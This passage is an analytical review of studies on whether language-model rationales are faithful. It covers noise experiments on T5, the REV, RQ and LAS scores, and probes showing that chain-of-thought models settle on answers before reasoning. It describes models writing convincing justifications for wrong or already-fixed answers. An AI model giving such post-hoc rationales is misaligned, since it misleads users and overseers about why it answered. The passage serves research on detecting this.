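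Of these outputs, the air-conditioning example comes closest to a reasonable-sounding rationale for a wrong prediction. At σ² = 20 the model wrongly answers "movie theatre" and gives a grammatical reason in the same form as its earlier one for "house". The reason makes no sense. A movie theatre is not a movie, but neither is a house, and this has nothing to do with air conditioning. It resembles the circular rationale for "boredom" more than the one for "backache". Chen and colleagues later cited both *WT5?!* and this study for the observation that models write reasonable-sounding rationales for wrong predictions.

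It is also the only one of the four questions' 16 outputs at noise levels of 20 or more that gives a wrong choice, the word "explanation:" and a complete sentence of explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues say they did not select the three questions in their appendix, including the one that produced this output, based on their results. Four questions are still far too few to estimate how often such answers occur.

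The other two questions show complications in the scoring. One asks what a computer might cause for a person using it to talk to their granddaughter. The gold label is "happiness", but on the clean question the model chose "stress" and gave the rationale that people use a computer to communicate with a granddaughter. It kept that label, with a similar rationale, up to σ² = 15. The label and rationale are both stable, but the label is wrong and the rationale gives no reason to expect stress.

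The remaining question is about communicating with a boss, and the gold label is "transfer of information". At σ² = 20, the model began with the correct choice and then wrote that "transfer of information is the only thing that is transfer of information". Because it left out the word "explanation:", the scoring rule counts the label as wrong despite the correct choice.

### Feature importance agreement

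The second test, which Wiegreffe and colleagues called *feature importance agreement*, checks whether a model relies on the same input words for its label and its rationale. If the words "hamburger" and "friends" led the model to answer "have fun", they should also influence its rationale.

They estimated the importance of a word from gradients. Before the model turns its scores for the next token into probabilities, each candidate token has a raw score, called a logit. The gradient measures how much a logit would change if the embedding of an input word moved very slightly. Write xᵢ for the embedding of the i-th input token and ℓₖ for the logit of the k-th output token. The importance of the input token for the label is

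a(xᵢ) = Σₖ ‖∂ℓₖ/∂xᵢ‖₁,

where the sum runs over the tokens of the label, and the double bars mean adding up the absolute values of all the entries in the gradient. The importance for the rationale is the same sum over the tokens of the rationale.

They then tested what happens without the important words:

1. Rank the input tokens in each example by their importance for the rationale.
2. Hide the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them, in both the training set and the test set.
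3. Train a new model on the examples with hidden words.
4. Compare its label accuracy with that of a model trained after hiding the same number of random words.

They also ran the test in the other direction, hiding the words that mattered most for the label and measuring RQ. In both directions, hiding the important words lowered the score more than hiding random ones. Hiding the words that mattered for the rationale lowered label accuracy, but by less than hiding the words that mattered for the label. They found the same pattern on e-SNLI and both versions of CoS-E, and concluded that the same words are important for labels and rationales.

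Comparing against random words is a weak test. In the hamburger question, almost any sensible ranking would put "hamburger" and "friends" above "a" and "to". Hiding "hamburger" and "friends" would hurt both labels and rationales, even if the model produced them by unrelated processes. Retraining is another problem, because the experimenter measures the damage in a new network trained with the words hidden, rather than in the network whose gradients were used to select them.

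The rankings are also uncertain. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared their gradients with a variant that multiplies each gradient by the input. The two methods did about equally well at finding words that mattered, but they mostly chose different ones. On average, they shared 17% of the tokens in their top 10%, 24% in their top 20% and 31% in their top 30%. If these are shares of the selected tokens, two random selections would share 10%, 20% and 30%.

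The first version of the study, from 2020, used a different method and reached a less favourable result. The researchers directly compared the importance scores for the label with those for the rationale, word by word, on e-SNLI and five-choice CoS-E. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores, which is 1 when they are in the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated, was close to zero. Kendall's τ, which compares the order in which the two lists rank the words, was also close to zero.

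When they ignored the signs of the scores, cosine similarity rose to about 0.6, which they called a moderate correlation. But on e-SNLI, importance was spread fairly evenly over the input words. Two lists of nearly equal positive numbers always have high cosine similarity, which alone could explain the 0.6.

The change of method may have corrected a real problem. In the later version, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that summing absolute values identified important words better than summing signed values, which can cancel out. The two methods also measure different things. The first compares the importance of every word for the label and the rationale. The later one tests only whether the words that matter for one tend to matter for the other more than random words do, so a model could fail the first test and pass the second.

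The later version contains a small example of this. For the hamburger question, the choice "have fun" was very important for the label. Importance for the rationale was spread more evenly, with peaks on words such as "trying".

Wiegreffe and colleagues published the study in November 2021 and concluded that their T5 models had the potential to produce faithful rationales because they passed both tests. They described the tests as a necessary check for faithfulness, but said that passing does not establish it. Because the noise test lacked a control and the word test was easy to pass, passing seems to be fairly modest evidence even that label and rationale are connected.

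### Gold labels and rationales for wrong answers

A rationale gets a higher RQ score when it leads the scoring model to the gold label. This is a reasonable test of whether the rationale supports the predicted label when that label is correct. But a rationale that supports a wrong prediction well will lead the scoring model away from the gold label and lower the score.

In the housework question from Chen and colleagues, the gold label is "get tired" and the model answered "backache" under noise. If a scoring model answers "get tired" from the question alone and the rationale changes its answer to "backache", this question adds −1 to the total before averaging. If the rationale is instead a row of quotation marks, the scoring model will probably still answer "get tired", which adds 0. RQ therefore gives nonsense a better score than a coherent argument for the model's own answer.

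This may help explain the shape of the RQ curve in the noise test. RQ was lowest at σ² = 20 and then rose as the outputs became incoherent. The lowest point could be where the model most often wrote readable rationales for wrong answers, or where partly incoherent rationales caused the most scoring errors. We can't tell which from the curve alone.

Wiegreffe and colleagues knew that a noisy rationale can point to a wrong answer. They mentioned that the repeated "a indigestion" at σ² = 30 gives the scoring model a signal for an incorrect choice. But they used this only to explain why RQ rises again, and did not count the rationales that supported wrong labels.

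The table uses invented outputs for the housework question to show how their test would classify a noise level at which most outputs were of one kind.

| Label under noise | Rationale under noise | Label | Rationale by RQ | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "get tired" | Argues for "get tired" | Stable | Stable | Connected |
| "backache" | Argues for "backache" | Unstable | Unstable | Connected |
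| "backache" | Nonsense | Unstable | Unstable | Connected |
| "backache" | Argues for "get tired" | Unstable | Stable | Not strongly connected |
| "get tired" | Nonsense | Stable | Unstable | Not strongly connected |

The test can detect a model whose explanations still support the gold label after its predicted label has changed. But it gives the same result for a coherent defence of "backache" as for nonsense. The difference matters to readers, who get an obvious warning that something has gone wrong only when the explanation is nonsense.

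*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), by Hase, Zhang and colleagues, had already used a different score. It also compares a scoring model's success with and without the rationale, but it counts a success when the scoring model predicts the task model's label, whether or not that label is correct. On the housework question, a scoring model that switches from "get tired" to "backache" after reading the rationale would add +1. The row of quotation marks would still add 0, so this score ranks the two rationales in the opposite order.

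A rationale can score highly on such a measure just by naming the label, a problem Hase and colleagues call *leakage*. They group rationales by whether the scoring model can predict the label from the rationale without seeing the question. They then average the gain within each group and take the unweighted mean of the two averages, so a model can't get a high score only by writing many rationales that reveal the label. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good explanation may well reveal the answer.

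People have sometimes overlooked the difference between the two kinds of score. For example, *FRAME* (2022), which proposes a way to evaluate rationale scores, cites both Hase and colleagues and Wiegreffe and colleagues for measuring how consistent a rationale is with the model's predicted label. Hase and colleagues did measure this, but Wiegreffe and colleagues measured the scoring models' accuracy on the task, which means agreement with the gold label.

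The choice of label makes no difference to an individual question when the task model is right, because the model's label is then the gold label. The model was right on about 91% of clean e-SNLI questions and about 56% of five-choice CoS-E questions. As noise increases, the model gets fewer questions right, so the two scores are guaranteed to agree on fewer questions. At the noise levels where wrong answers are most common, RQ is therefore least informative about whether rationales support the model's labels.

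## Chen et al.: rationales for wrong answers under noise

To learn whether a rationale supports a wrong answer, researchers have to score it against that answer instead of the gold label. Chen and colleagues' score, REV, does this, although they designed it mainly to give credit only for new information that supports the label. For example, a model can explain the answer "refrigerator" by writing that mushrooms keep fresh in the refrigerator. A score based on how well readers can predict the label would be high because the rationale repeats the answer, even though it gives no reason for choosing a refrigerator.

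### How REV works

REV compares each rationale with a *vacuous baseline*, a sentence that only combines the question and the label. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the label "refrigerator", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." Chen and colleagues generated these sentences with a version of T5 trained to turn questions and answers into statements. For natural language inference, they instead filled in a template saying that the premise implies, contradicts or is unrelated to the hypothesis, then had another model reword the result so that the scoring models could not rely on the template.

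Write x for the question, y for the label, r for the rationale and b for the baseline. The procedure is:

1. Fine-tune a T5 model, g′, to produce the gold label from the baseline alone.
2. Fine-tune another T5 model, g, to produce the gold label from the baseline and the human-written rationale.
3. Take the label y and rationale r that the task model gives for a test question, and build b from x and y.
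4. Find the probability that each scoring model gives to y, and compute

REV = log g[r, b](y) − log g′[b](y).

Both scoring models learn from gold labels, but in steps 3 and 4 y is whatever label the task model gave, right or wrong.

Suppose the task model answers "backache". g′ gives "backache" a probability of 0.25 from the baseline alone, and g gives it 0.90 when the rationale is added. REV is then ln 0.90 − ln 0.25 = 1.28, so the rationale made the label 3.6 times as probable. If the rationale had lowered the probability to 0.10, REV would be −0.92. These probabilities are invented, but scores near 1.28 are common in the examples below.

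A positive score is supposed to mean that the rationale supports the label with new information. A score of zero means it adds nothing to the baseline, and a negative score means it does not support the label. The score for a test set is the average over its questions.

g′ must often give the label a low probability, even though the baseline already contains it. No probability can exceed 1, so REV can't exceed −log g′[b](y), and a score of 1.36 is possible only if g′ gave the label a probability of 0.26 or less. The probability is probably this low because neither scoring model receives the question or the choices separately. Each has to infer which words of the baseline were the answer, and in the mushroom sentence these could be "refrigerator", "in the refrigerator" or even "personal mushrooms".

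REV's full name is Rationale Evaluation with conditional 𝒱-information. Information theory already has a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, called mutual information, but calculating it requires the true probabilities and assumes unlimited computing power. 𝒱-information counts only what some chosen family of models, 𝒱, can extract. The average REV estimates

I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | R, B),

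where each H is the lowest average value of −log(probability of the label) that a model in the family can reach with the information after the bar. In theory this difference is never negative, because a model could simply ignore the rationale. In practice it can be, because g learned from human-written rationales and Chen and colleagues then apply it to other text, including the output of a model disrupted by noise.

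### Comparing REV with RQ and LAS

Chen et al. compared REV with RQ and LAS, the score from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. The scores differ in the label they use and in the data used to train their scoring models.

| Score | Label used in scoring | Training data for the scoring models | Score for one rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| RQ | Gold label | Gold labels and human-written rationales | −1, 0 or 1 |
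| LAS | Task model's label | The task model's own labels and rationales | −1, 0 or 1, before averaging by group |
| REV | Task model's label | Gold labels and human-written rationales | Any number up to −log g′[b](y) |

The scores for the desk-drawer answer depend heavily on which label is used. RQ is +1 because the rationale about offices led the scoring model to the gold label, while LAS is −1 and REV is −4.75 because the rationale made "desk" over a hundred times less probable. For the "hotel room" answer to the bath question, RQ is −1 and REV is 0.32.

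LAS gives equal weight to two groups of rationales, those that reveal the label and those that don't, so a few rationales in the smaller group can change the score a lot. According to *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, about 97% of the human explanations in e-SNLI reveal the label, so the remaining 3% count as much as the other 97%.

REV also combines whether the rationale supports the label with whether it contains anything new, which someone studying wrong answers might want to measure separately. *FRAME* proposes that a score for consistency between rationale and label should be highest when the rationale is just the predicted label, whereas REV should be about zero for such a rationale. A low REV may therefore mean that the rationale supports something else, or only that it repeats the label.

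Chen and colleagues checked REV against human judgment in two ways. First, crowd workers rated rationales from four sources for 230 ECQA questions. Human-written rationales scored highest, followed by those from a model given the gold label, the label-first model, and the rationale-first model. Average REV produced the same ranking, while LAS and RQ put the rationale-first model above the label-first one. Second, they tested REV on 250 rationales that GPT-3 had written for gold labels. In 80% of cases, the sign of REV matched people's judgments of whether the rationale supported the label.

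These results are encouraging, but they don't show how well REV agrees with people about wrong answers given under noise. Neither check included noisy outputs. The 250 labels were all correct, and although the ratings of the 230 questions include some wrong answers, the published results don't separate them from the right ones.

### Average scores under noise

Chen and colleagues used noise to test the three scores. They reasoned that noise makes labels and rationales worse, so a good score should respond to it. They fine-tuned T5-Large (about 770 million parameters) on 7,598 ECQA questions, once in each output order, and tested both versions on 2,194 others. They added embedding noise as Wiegreffe and colleagues did and plotted the average scores at each noise level for all answers, right answers and wrong answers.

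The label-first model's accuracy fell as the noise increased, but its average REV did not drop until σ² passed about 20. Chen et al. say this is probably because the rationales still gave new information supporting the labels, including the incorrect ones. They take the drop above that level to mean that the model could no longer make up rationales for such noisy inputs.

RQ behaved quite differently for this model. As more of the labels became wrong, rationales for wrong answers increasingly determined RQ's average. With the rationale-first model, REV and RQ followed similar trends. LAS changed little for either model. Chen et al. suggest that LAS's scoring model, which is trained on the task model's output, can overfit to degenerate pairs of labels and rationales.

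Chen et al. began by saying that a good score should respond to noise, but then found that REV for the label-first model stayed level through much of it. Their explanation is that the rationales kept supporting the labels even as the labels became wrong. It is also possible that REV failed to detect that the rationales were getting worse. The curve is consistent with both explanations, so we need the printed outputs to help decide between them.

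### The label-first model and the housework question

Chen et al. show the label-first model's output for the housework question at seven noise levels. The last column of the table converts REV into the factor by which the rationale raised the label's probability.

| σ² | Label | Rationale, in brief | REV | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5 and 10 | "get tired" (correct) | If you do housework all day, it's likely to happen if you are getting tired | 1.36 | 3.9 |
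| 15 | "backache" | Backache is a condition of being tired, and a day of housework is likely to tire you | 1.29 | 3.6 |
| 20 | "boredom" | Boredom is being unable to do something, and people get bored easily when they are bored | 0.72 | 2.1 |
| 25 | "backache" | Backache is being unable to move in a straight line, and people can't move forward if they are unable to | 1.33 | 3.8 |
| 30 | None | Text about banishing oneself from one's own body | 0 | 1.0 |

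The output at σ² = 15 is the clearest example of the reported behaviour. The label is wrong, but the rationale connects it plausibly to the question, and REV is almost as high as for the correct answer. The model had answered the same question correctly at σ² = 10, so it could answer it with less noise.

The score of 1.36 for the correct answer is surprising, though, because that rationale does little more than repeat the question and the label, so by REV's definition it should score about zero. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Hanjie Chen, the first author of the REV study, later reported the same weakness. Merely restating the question earned an average REV of 0.436, more than any type of rationale in *RORA*'s main results, including the human-written ones for ECQA (0.284). *RORA* objects that people judging a rationale have always read the question, whereas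 REV's scoring models have not.

This fits the earlier guess about why g′ is uncertain. If a rationale repeats the question, g can compare it with the baseline and identify the leftover words as the answer. The rationale for "backache" at σ² = 15 also repeats the question in its second sentence. That sentence supports "get tired", but it may have helped g identify "backache" as the answer. Some of the 1.29 may therefore be unrelated to whether the rationale supports "backache".

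Repeating the question can't explain the score at σ² = 25, where the rationale never mentions housework. The question and the label "backache" are unchanged, so the baseline should be too, and we can compare the two scores directly. The nonsense about moving in a straight line made "backache" about 4% more probable than the passable rationale did. Both rationales begin by defining backache. Human-written ECQA rationales often begin by defining the correct choice, so g may have learned that the thing defined is usually the answer. But beginning with a definition doesn't reliably produce a high score, since "Bark is covering" also begins by defining its label, "bark", and scored −4.37.

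The rationale for "backache" at σ² = 15 might lead readers to accept the label, but at σ² = 25 they would probably notice that something had gone wrong. The explanation for "boredom" at σ² = 20 is circular, though readers could easily miss that. REV ranks these outputs differently, with the strangest one first. It may measure how clearly the text identifies a label more than how good a reason the text gives for it.

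The human-written rationale for this question is also poor. It defines "get tired" as no longer wanting something because you are bored with it or annoyed by it. With that definition, "boredom" seems a fairly reasonable answer, and it's harder to say how much of the strangeness at σ² = 20 comes from the noise and how much from the training data.

The score of 0 at σ² = 30 is hard to interpret. It can hardly mean that the rationale restates the label, because the output contains no recognisable label. If many outputs lost their format in this way, some of the drop in average REV above σ² = 20 could be due to the model no longer giving answers, as happened at high noise in the T5 experiments of Wiegreffe and colleagues.

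### The rationale-first model and the bathing question

Chen and colleagues show the rationale-first model's answers to the question "What happens when not paying attention when bathing?" The choices are "dry skin", "using soap", "reading newspaper", "shampoo" and "slip and fall", and the last is correct.

| σ² | Rationale, in brief | Label | REV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 5 | Bathing without paying attention can cause a slip and fall | "slip and fall" | 1.28 |
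| 10 | Nearly the same | "slip and fall" | 1.24 |
| 15 | Bathing is washing the body, and not paying attention means not paying enough attention | "slip and fall" | 1.20 |
| 20 | Bathing is washing and rinsing, and paying attention means paying attention to something | "reading newspaper" | −0.15 |
| 25 | Paying attention is a sign of being aware of what is going on around you | "dry skin" | −0.17 |
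| 30 | A passage about human needs that breaks down into fragments of words | "slip and fall" | −0.85 |

At σ² = 20 and 25, nothing in the rationales supports the wrong answers, a newspaper and dry skin, and REV is slightly negative both times. A score of −0.15 means the rationale lowered the label's probability by about 14%, so it is closer to irrelevant than to an argument against the label. A reader would still have reason to doubt these answers, because they don't follow from the rationales before them. There was no such reason for doubt when the label-first model answered "backache" at σ² = 15.

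In this example, the rationale deteriorates before the label does. At σ² = 15, the rationale no longer mentions slipping or falling, but the label is still correct. REV barely changes, perhaps because the text still repeats words from the question. At σ² = 30, the model returns to the correct answer even though its rationale is the worst of all.

This recovery may be luck. Chen and colleagues made the rationale-first model pick from the five choices, so it always gives a label, even when its rationale is garbled, and a blind guess would be correct one time in five. The label-first model wrote its labels freely and produced none at the same noise level.

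Making the model pick from a fixed set of choices could also have caused the mismatches at σ² = 20 and 25. If the rationale-first model had written its label freely, it might have written one that fitted its rationale, even if that label was not among the choices.

The two examples also use different questions. It may be harder to connect a rationale about bathing to a newspaper than one about housework to backache, whether the model writes the rationale or the answer first. A better experiment would give both models the same questions and have each choose its labels in both ways. If the rationale-first model's wrong answers still lacked support when it wrote them freely, the order would be a more convincing explanation.

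Without noise, the label-first and rationale-first models have similar average REV on ECQA, at 0.584 and 0.560. The gap is wider on CoS-E, where the averages are 0.231 and 0.120. The small gap suggests that forcing a choice does little harm on ECQA when the question is clean. It may do more harm under noise, when the rationale gives less guidance about which choice to take.

### How often does this happen?

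Chen and colleagues don't say what share of the wrong answers had a supporting rationale. Their evidence is average scores, the two worked examples and their own statement that they observed the behaviour. They don't say how they chose the examples, so we can't estimate a rate from them either.

The share of rationales with positive scores can't be calculated from the averages. Ten rationales that each score 0.6 have the same average as eight that score 1.2 and two that score −1.8, though only 80% of the second group have positive scores. Separate averages for right and wrong answers have the same limitation. A few very negative scores, like the −4.75 for "desk", could also pull an average down even when many labels are well supported.

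They could have counted the wrong answers with a positive REV at each noise level, since they had already computed a score for every question. But the count would include the nonsense about backache at σ² = 25, as well as false statements, which they acknowledge that REV does not detect. In another of their examples, the question is where to put a car near your house. The false sentence "Driveways are located in cars", taken from a collection of general facts, scored 0.43, almost as much as the human-written rationale that a car can be put in the driveway, which scored 0.48.

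They also warn that REV may reward a rationale for an incorrect prediction, and suggest that future scores might penalise this. Rewarding such rationales is a serious problem when ranking explanations by usefulness, because "backache" with its nonsensical definition scored 1.33 while the average human-written ECQA rationale scored 0.79. But a score has to be able to reward them if it is used to test whether a model supports its wrong predictions with rationales. Chen et al. recommend using REV alongside accuracy, which at least shows how many of the labels are wrong.

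Jiang and colleagues raise a broader doubt about REV. They tested it on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts, and compared its scores with human ratings of individual rationales. The correlation was 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. REV scored Flan-T5 Large's rationales higher than those of GPT-4, a much larger model, although raters gave Flan-T5 Large an average of only 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 3 and GPT-4 an average of 2.69.

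This result may not fully apply to the noise experiment. Jiang and colleagues point out that a baseline sentence can reveal the label almost completely, leaving very little for REV to measure, and this is an obvious risk when the only labels are true and false. REV worked much more as intended on ECQA, where every question has its own choices. Human-written rationales averaged 0.284 there, while sentences that only combined the question and the answer averaged 0.013. The low correlation on StrategyQA is still a good reason not to rely heavily on any single rationale's score.

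There is evidence that the flat REV curve reflects a real effect. REV fell below zero for wrong answers in the bathing example, so it can respond when a rationale under noise does not fit its label. Readers can also see without REV that the output at σ² = 15 gives a reason for "backache". The experiment is therefore good evidence that a label-first model can generate a rationale for a wrong answer produced by noise, but much weaker evidence that it usually does.

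A small study with human raters could settle the question. At each noise level, researchers could randomly sample 100 wrong answers, show raters the original question with the model's label and rationale, and ask whether the rationale supports the label and whether they find it convincing. They would need to report outputs without a label separately. The ratings would show how common the "backache" case is compared with nonsense, and whether convincing rationales for wrong answers are most frequent within a certain range of noise.

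### Did earlier studies report the same thing?

Chen and colleagues describe how their model makes up rationales for wrong predictions under noise, then add that "prior work also reports this finding", citing *WT5?!* and the study by Wiegreffe and colleagues. A study reports this finding only if it shows a model giving a wrong label for a perturbed input and then writing a plausible rationale for that label.

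Narang and colleagues only warned that a model might make up its explanations, and they did not perturb any inputs. Their warning applies equally to right and wrong answers. A model that correctly answers "get tired" and invents its reason would fit their warning, but not what Chen et al. observed.

Wiegreffe and colleagues added noise, but none of their printed outputs shows a plausible rationale for a wrong answer caused by it. The closest case is the answer "movie theatre", but its rationale made no sense. The wrong answer "stress" does not count, because their model also gave it on the clean question.

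More relevantly, they note in their appendix that RQ can be negative because a rationale may explain an incorrect label. They describe this as a limitation of their score rather than a finding about the model, since a low value could come from bad rationales or bad labels. The result they present, that labels and rationales respond to noise in similar ways, was favourable to the model.

Chen and colleagues write that their model can "make up reasonable-sounding rationales". These are almost the same words as a warning in *WT5?!* that Wiegreffe and colleagues quote, which may explain the citation. *WT5?!* raised this as a possibility, and Wiegreffe and colleagues repeated it as a reason for their tests. If Chen and colleagues took the phrase from there, they presented the possibility as a finding of both studies.

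A fair citation would say that Narang et al. warned that models might make up explanations, and that Wiegreffe et al. noted that rationales can explain incorrect labels and printed one rough example under noise. It could also mention the 2018 e-SNLI study, which included a real case of a plausible rationale for a wrong answer ("neutral", in an example about posing for a picture), although without noise.

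The sentence is in the version Chen et al. published at the Association for Computational Linguistics conference in July 2023. Someone who relies on it would believe that three studies had independently found the same behaviour under noise, when only Chen et al. reported it as a finding, from T5-Large models trained on one dataset.

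## Why the rationale supports whatever label the model gives

A label-first model can answer "backache" without first having an argument for it. After the label, it writes the kind of text that followed labels in its training data, which was nearly always an argument for the label. This is enough to produce what Chen and colleagues saw, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

### The label becomes part of the input

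Write x for the question, y for the label and r for the rationale. A label-first model gives the whole output the probability

p(y, r | x) = p(y | x) × p(r | x, y).

The model first writes the label y with probability p(y | x), which does not depend on the rationale r, so how well the model could explain a label does not affect which label it gives. It then writes the rationale with probability p(r | x, y), so the rationale depends on the label already written, whether right or wrong.

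Suppose that on a noisy version of the housework question, the model gives "backache" a probability of 0.35 and "get tired", the correct answer, 0.30, so it writes "backache". Suppose also that the most probable rationale has a probability of 0.01 for "backache" and 0.02 for "get tired". (These probabilities are all invented.) The complete output with "get tired" would then be more probable (0.30 × 0.02 = 0.006) than the one with "backache" (0.35 × 0.01 = 0.0035). A search over complete outputs would find the correct answer, but a model that picks one token at a time never compares complete outputs.

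The word "backache" also looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.35 or 0.99. The network's internal state may keep some trace of the close second choice, which could influence later tokens. But the human-written rationales don't discuss how close the decision was, so training on them doesn't teach the model to mention it.

In the older model that Camburu and colleagues built, a separate classifier chooses the label before the model generates the explanation. They inserted the label as the first word of the explanation, using the gold label in training and the classifier's prediction at test time. When they graded the explanations for the first 100 test pairs, they counted only the 80 with a correct label, since they did not expect a correct explanation of a wrong label. Their results therefore don't show how well the explanations supported the 20 wrong labels.

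### What the model learns from human rationales

Rajani and colleagues trained one of their models to generate the worker's explanation from a prompt made up of the question, the choices, the gold answer and the word "because". They called this set-up *rationalization*. In their other set-up, *reasoning*, they left out the answer and ended the prompt with "commonsense says". When they used the rationalization model on new questions, a predicted label replaced the gold answer, and nothing in the prompt distinguished the two.

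Some human rationales hardly depend on the question. While collecting e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues noticed workers filling in templates, such as "[premise] implies [hypothesis]" for entailment. A template like this fits any two sentences, so a model that learns it can justify a label whether or not the label is right. Camburu and colleagues had workers replace these explanations, which made up 11% of the total, but Chen and colleagues found that most e-SNLI rationales, both human and generated, still follow a template for their label. The human ones have an average REV of only 0.08.

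The training objective doesn't correct for any of this. For the rationale, it is to reduce

L = −Σₜ log p(r*ₜ | x, y*, r*₁, …, r*ₜ₋₁),

where y* is the gold label and r*ₜ is the t-th token of the human-written rationale. The loss L is low when the model makes the human's words probable. It does not measure how the network arrives at a label.

Two networks could both label a premise and hypothesis "contradiction", one by comparing the two sentences and the other by reacting to the word "nobody", which is common in hypotheses that contradict their premise. If both then give the same probabilities to the words of the human explanation, they have the same loss. The explanation would describe only the first network accurately, but training would not push the second network toward a different one.

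### How noise can strengthen the label's influence

Wiegreffe et al. and Chen et al. added noise that left the written label intact. The noise made the question less informative, so the rationale probably depended more on the label.

Take two possible rationales, one arguing for "get tired" and one for "backache", and suppose the model has already written "backache". The clean question makes the rationale for "get tired" more probable, while the written label makes the rationale for "backache" more probable. With invented odds, and assuming that the two influences simply multiply:

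| | Clean question | Noisy question |
|---|---|---|
| How strongly the question favours the "get tired" rationale | 10 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| How strongly the label favours the "backache" rationale | 20 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| Combined odds on the "backache" rationale | 2 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| Probability of the "backache" rationale | 67% | 93% |

A real network may not combine its inputs this neatly, but the example also suggests why a rationale sometimes fails to support its label. The desk-drawer question had no noise, and its wording may have led the rationale to point to an office even though the label was "desk".

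With enough noise, this advantage disappears because the model stops writing a recognisable label, and the damaged question may also disrupt the rest of its text. The model should therefore produce coherent defences of wrong answers at moderate noise and nonsense at high noise. The housework outputs roughly fit this pattern, though the strange definition of backache at σ² = 25 shows that the change isn't smooth.

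Neither team measured the label's influence directly. An experimenter could do so by making the model start its answer with "backache" at every noise level and asking raters whether the rationale supports that label. If noise strengthens the label's influence, raters should say yes more often at moderate noise than on the clean question.

### An explanation for every label

Kumar and Talukdar showed in *NILE* that a model can write an explanation for a label that nobody has chosen. They fine-tuned three copies of the language model GPT-2 on e-SNLI, each on the explanations for only one label: entailment, contradiction or neutral. All three copies then wrote an explanation for each new pair of sentences. Only one label is correct, so at least two of the explanations supported a wrong label. They point out that the entailment copy might have to write something like "A dog is a cat".

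Another network then read the sentences and all three explanations and chose a label. For comparison, the researchers built a version that chose the label from the sentences alone and then attached the explanation already generated for that label, so the explanation could not have influenced the choice. Five people judged the explanations for the first 100 test pairs. On average, they approved 81.4 from this version and 82.4 from a version that used the explanations to choose labels. The two versions had almost the same number of correct labels, 90 and 91, so the raters' approval did not reveal whether an explanation had affected the label.

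Even a network that receives explanations may not use their content. It could tell from the style that an explanation supports entailment, then decide from the two sentences alone whether entailment holds. To check for this, Kumar and Talukdar replaced each explanation with a random one written for the same label but a different pair. Accuracy fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%. They then trained the network to prefer the explanation that belonged to the pair over others of the same type. After this training, the same replacement reduced accuracy from 91.3% to 35.3%.

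The raters judged whether the explanation of the chosen label was correct, but did not rate the explanations of the rejected labels. *NILE* therefore shows that a generator will write something for any label, but not how convincing the text is when the label is wrong.

### Could the label and the rationale share a cause?

One objection is that p(r | x, y) depends on the question as well as the label, and the same network produces both the label and the rationale. If a representation of tiredness led T5 to answer "backache", that representation would still be available when T5 wrote the rationale. Mentioning tiredness might also be the easiest way to imitate a human explanation. The rationale would then support the label because both came from the same representation, and it would be faithful to some degree.

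A network that produces both a label and an explanation may base them on the same information, but it doesn't have to. The network that Camburu and colleagues trained on hypotheses alone usually chose the right label, but a similar network trained to write explanations scored only 6.83 out of 100. A model often doesn't need the premise to choose the correct label, but it usually needs it to write a correct explanation. A model with access to both sentences could therefore choose its label by a shortcut and still use the premise to write a good explanation.

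Forcing the model to start with a label it did not choose would help test the objection. Suppose the experimenter makes it begin with "get tired" on the noisy question, where it gave "backache" a probability of 0.35 and "get tired" 0.30. The model did not select "get tired", so the rationale cannot describe how it did. If raters find this rationale as supportive as the one for "backache", then support is poor evidence of a shared cause. If labels that the model chose get consistently better support, this would count in favour of the objection. The two labels need similar probabilities because an improbable label would be harder to defend anyway.

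An even more informative test is to change the label through a known cause and see whether the rationale mentions that cause. Biased prompts do this by adding a misleading cue to the text, while *activation steering* changes the numbers inside the network. Researchers have mostly used steering on models that write their reasoning before the answer, so these studies also provide evidence on whether reasoning first removes the problem.

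### Does writing the reasoning first help?

In the rationale-first order, the probability of the output becomes

p(r, y | x) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r).

When a model writes its rationale before its label, there is not yet a written label for the rationale to support. Camburu and colleagues thought this order gave more reason to trust that a correct label came from the right reasons. In Chen and colleagues' rationale-first example, the wrong labels given under noise lacked the support that "backache" had.

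Even when the rationale is written first, the network might settle on an answer before it writes anything. Kumar and Talukdar argued in *NILE* that a model trained to explain the correct label has to work out that label first. The rationale would then still depend on an answer that the reader has not seen yet.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for such an answer in five models: Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. These models can follow instructions and write out their reasoning, but their developers did not train them specifically for long reasoning. The researchers gave them four kinds of yes/no question:

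- Does a sentence contain an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima?
- Does a statement follow from a few facts about the order of some objects?
- Is an action socially acceptable?
- Is a sentence about sport plausible?

Each prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:". Cox and colleagues first checked whether the models needed the reasoning. They took 50 correct answers for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis and asked for the answer again. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. When they instead replaced the reasoning with a similar version that contained a mistake, the models changed 52% to 78% of their answers about anachronisms. So a model may have an answer before it reasons and still change it when given a contrary argument.

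The ellipsis test probably understates how much reasoning matters. It never changed any of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers to the ordering questions, but in a separate test with different prompts, reasoning raised the model's accuracy on those questions from 72.4% to 83.2%.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning

A *probe* is a simple calculation that tries to read some fact from a network's internal numbers. Cox and colleagues recorded the internal vector at the colon after "step by step", before the model had written any reasoning. They averaged these vectors over the training questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

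w = μ(yes) − μ(no).

They predicted the model's answer to a new question by measuring how closely the question's vector pointed in the direction w. The AUC in the table is the chance that a random question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than a random one it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

| Task | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
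|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Social | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
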